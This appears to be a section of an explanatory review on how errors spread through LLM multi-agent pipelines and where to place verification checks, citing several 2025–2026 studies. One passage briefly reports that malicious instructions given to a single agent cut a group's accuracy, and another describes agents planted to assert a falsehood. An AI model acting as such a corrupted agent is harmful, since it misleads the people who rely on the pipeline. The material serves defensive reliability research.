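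### How much earlier handoffs add

Estimating influence over several handoffs is useful only if the earlier handoffs add information. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* by predicting from the records of finished runs whether the last agent's answer was wrong. In one version, each sender's risk included risk from earlier agents. In the other, it depended only on signs of uncertainty in the sender's own answer.

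For a chain of four small Qwen agents, including the earlier agents raised the score from 0.631 to 0.655. The score is the chance that the method assigns a higher risk to a wrong answer than to a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The gain was small, but it appeared in all nine combinations of model size and question set.

Ganguly and colleagues also gave each handoff two effects, one for when the sender is right and one for when it is wrong. If the sender has a 30% chance of being wrong, the method weights the second effect at 30%. This lets the method represent a receiver that spots a mistake and becomes less likely to be wrong, which an ordinary positive weight can't do. The two-effect version beat one that learned a single adjustment for each handoff in all 54 comparisons on math and medical questions, typically by about 0.02. The two-effect version needs the receiver's answer before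 it can score a handoff, so it can help decide which finished reports to check but can't forecast a run.

### Removing links also removes corrections

Removing the handoffs that rank highest for spreading errors may also remove information that other agents need.

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with six GPT-3.5 agents. They began with a link between every pair of agents and removed links at random until only a chain remained. On 500 questions the group had answered correctly, they made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the final answer became wrong. On 500 questions the group had got wrong, they gave one agent the right answer.

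The chain reduced the effect of a wrong answer by up to 19% compared with the fully linked group. But the fully linked group increased the effect of a right answer by 10.5% compared with the chain. Overall accuracy was highest with an intermediate number of links.

These percentages probably understate the differences, because Shen and colleagues divided each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. That square root is about 2.2 in the fully linked group but only 1 or 1.4 in the chain. If all six agents had similar effects, a 19% lower adjusted score would mean that a wrong answer changed the final answer about 55% less often in the chain. By the same reasoning, a right answer would have been about twice as effective in the fully linked group as in the chain.

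Influence depends on more than the number of links. In a later test with GPT-4o, malicious instructions to one agent reduced accuracy by up to 11.8% in simple layouts such as chains and trees, although the earlier test had made chains look robust. This is probably because correct information in a chain has to pass through every agent along the way, so one corrupted agent can block all of it.

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems via Causal Inference* (2026) gives individual examples of what happens when an agent is removed. In one, removing an agent that only repeated what the others knew cut the amount of text processed by 28.5%, and the answer stayed correct. In another, removing a useful source of knowledge turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Removing links also can't repair an error that all the remaining agents share.

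### Where to put one check

Checking a handoff can reduce errors without cutting off correct information. In the five-agent example, suppose we can afford one check, which halves the weight of whichever handoff we put it on. Without it, the reader's influence on the publisher is 0.339. The table assumes no limit on returned drafts:

| Handoff with the check | Remaining influence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
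| Writer to reviewer | 0.140 | 59% |
| Reviewer to publisher | 0.170 | 50% |
| Reader to analyst | 0.247 | 27% |
| Analyst to writer | 0.247 | 27% |
| Reader to writer | 0.262 | 23% |
| Reviewer to writer | 0.280 | 18% |

Every route from reader to publisher uses the handoff from writer to reviewer, and routes through the loop use it more than once. A change that goes round the loop once passes the check twice, so a quarter of its influence remains. Every route also uses the handoff from reviewer to publisher, but only once.

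We can get a similar ranking for small reductions directly from the inverse matrix. For each handoff, we multiply the source's influence on the sender by the handoff weight, then by the receiver's influence on the final agent. For writer to reviewer, this is 0.943 × 0.6 × 0.857, or about 0.485. Dividing by the reader's influence on the publisher, 0.339, gives 1.43, so cutting this weight by 1% cuts that influence by about 1.43%. The same cut reduces it by 1% for reviewer to publisher and by 0.43% for the return link.

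The best place to halve a weight changes if mistakes can start anywhere. Suppose the reader, analyst, writer and reviewer all make equally large mistakes equally often. Halving the weight from reviewer to publisher still halves the influence of all four, but halving the weight from writer to reviewer now reduces their combined influence by only 41%, because the reviewer's own mistakes can go straight to the publisher.

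### A check has to recognize the error

These figures assume that the check works equally well everywhere. In the pipeline that Singh and Pawar tested, checks caught about 78% of the wrong numbers still present in the researcher's notes, but only 44% of those still present in the writer's prose. Applying those rates to the five-agent example changes the ranking:

| What the check covers | Share caught | Reduction in the reader's influence |
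|---|---|---|
| Reader's notes, before anyone reads them | 78% | 78% |
| Writer-to-reviewer handoff | 44% | 53% |
| Reader-to-analyst handoff only | 78% | 43% |

Checking the notes before anyone reads them is now the best choice. But if the check covers only the analyst's copy, the writer still receives unchecked notes, and the benefit falls by almost half.

Catching an error doesn't guarantee that the next agent will correct it. Singh and Pawar's checks caught 266 altered figures, but in about a third of those cases the next agent removed the wrong number without including the right one. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6% to 68.6%, while the average quality score fell from 4.16 to 3.93 out of 5. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower score to the missing figures.

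A check can also fail for the same reason as the agent it checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) compares automated tests that use the agents' tools with an independent reviewer that doesn't. The tests require fewer resources than the reviewer while the tools work, but they become unreliable when the tools fail. If we measured a test's catch rate only while the tools were working, we would overestimate how much protection it gives during a fault.

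### Does better placement help real agents?

Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, uses an inverse matrix to place reliable agents, or correctors, among unreliable ones. The model assumes that agents move toward their neighbors' average opinion and that a corrector pulls its own position toward the truth. If *T* is the inverse matrix and *w* is the corrector's strength, placing it at agent *i* reduces the model's measure of total error by

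*w*(*T*₁ᵢ² + *T*₂ᵢ² + …) / (1 + *w**T*ᵢᵢ)

The sum is large when agent *i* has strong influence on many others. The method adds the corrector that gives the largest reduction per unit of cost, recalculates *T*, and repeats. A fuller version guarantees at least 63% of the greatest reduction possible for the same budget.

The experiments on language models used a simpler rule, placing correctors on the agents with the most links. Itkin linked 25 copies of a small Qwen model and made six of them keep asserting a falsehood. The agents had no evidence of their own, only their neighbors' opinions. The truth won half the time with about two correctors placed by this rule, or about seven placed at random.

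In another test, the advantage of good placement fell from 75 percentage points to zero as the agents got more evidence of their own to check the claim against. This fits Hsu and colleagues' explanation that agents with access to the evidence weaken the errors they inherit.

Yu and colleagues used REPA in two ways, one of which was to choose which agent to repair. They disabled one or two agents by making them return a placeholder. REPA then compared each agent's decline with the decline expected from the agents whose output it read, and selected the agent with the largest unexplained drop. Restoring that agent's original instructions raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged pipeline's 32%. REPA's choices worked better than picking an agent at random, always picking the last one, or picking the one whose output had changed most.

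For the retrieval test, they left the pipeline undamaged and gave documents from a search to one agent chosen with REPA. This improved accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over giving no documents, and used 16% more text. It was also more accurate than giving the documents to the agents at the start of the pipeline. Giving them to every agent used much more text. Compared with that, giving them to the single agent was 4 points more accurate with the largest model, 2 points less accurate with Qwen3.5-9B, and even less accurate with Qwen2.5-14B.

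The repair test gives better evidence that REPA chooses well, because every method could restore exactly one agent. But a placeholder is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. The retrieval test is closer to ordinary use, but it had no comparison in which one randomly chosen agent got the documents, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point gain came from the choice of agent.
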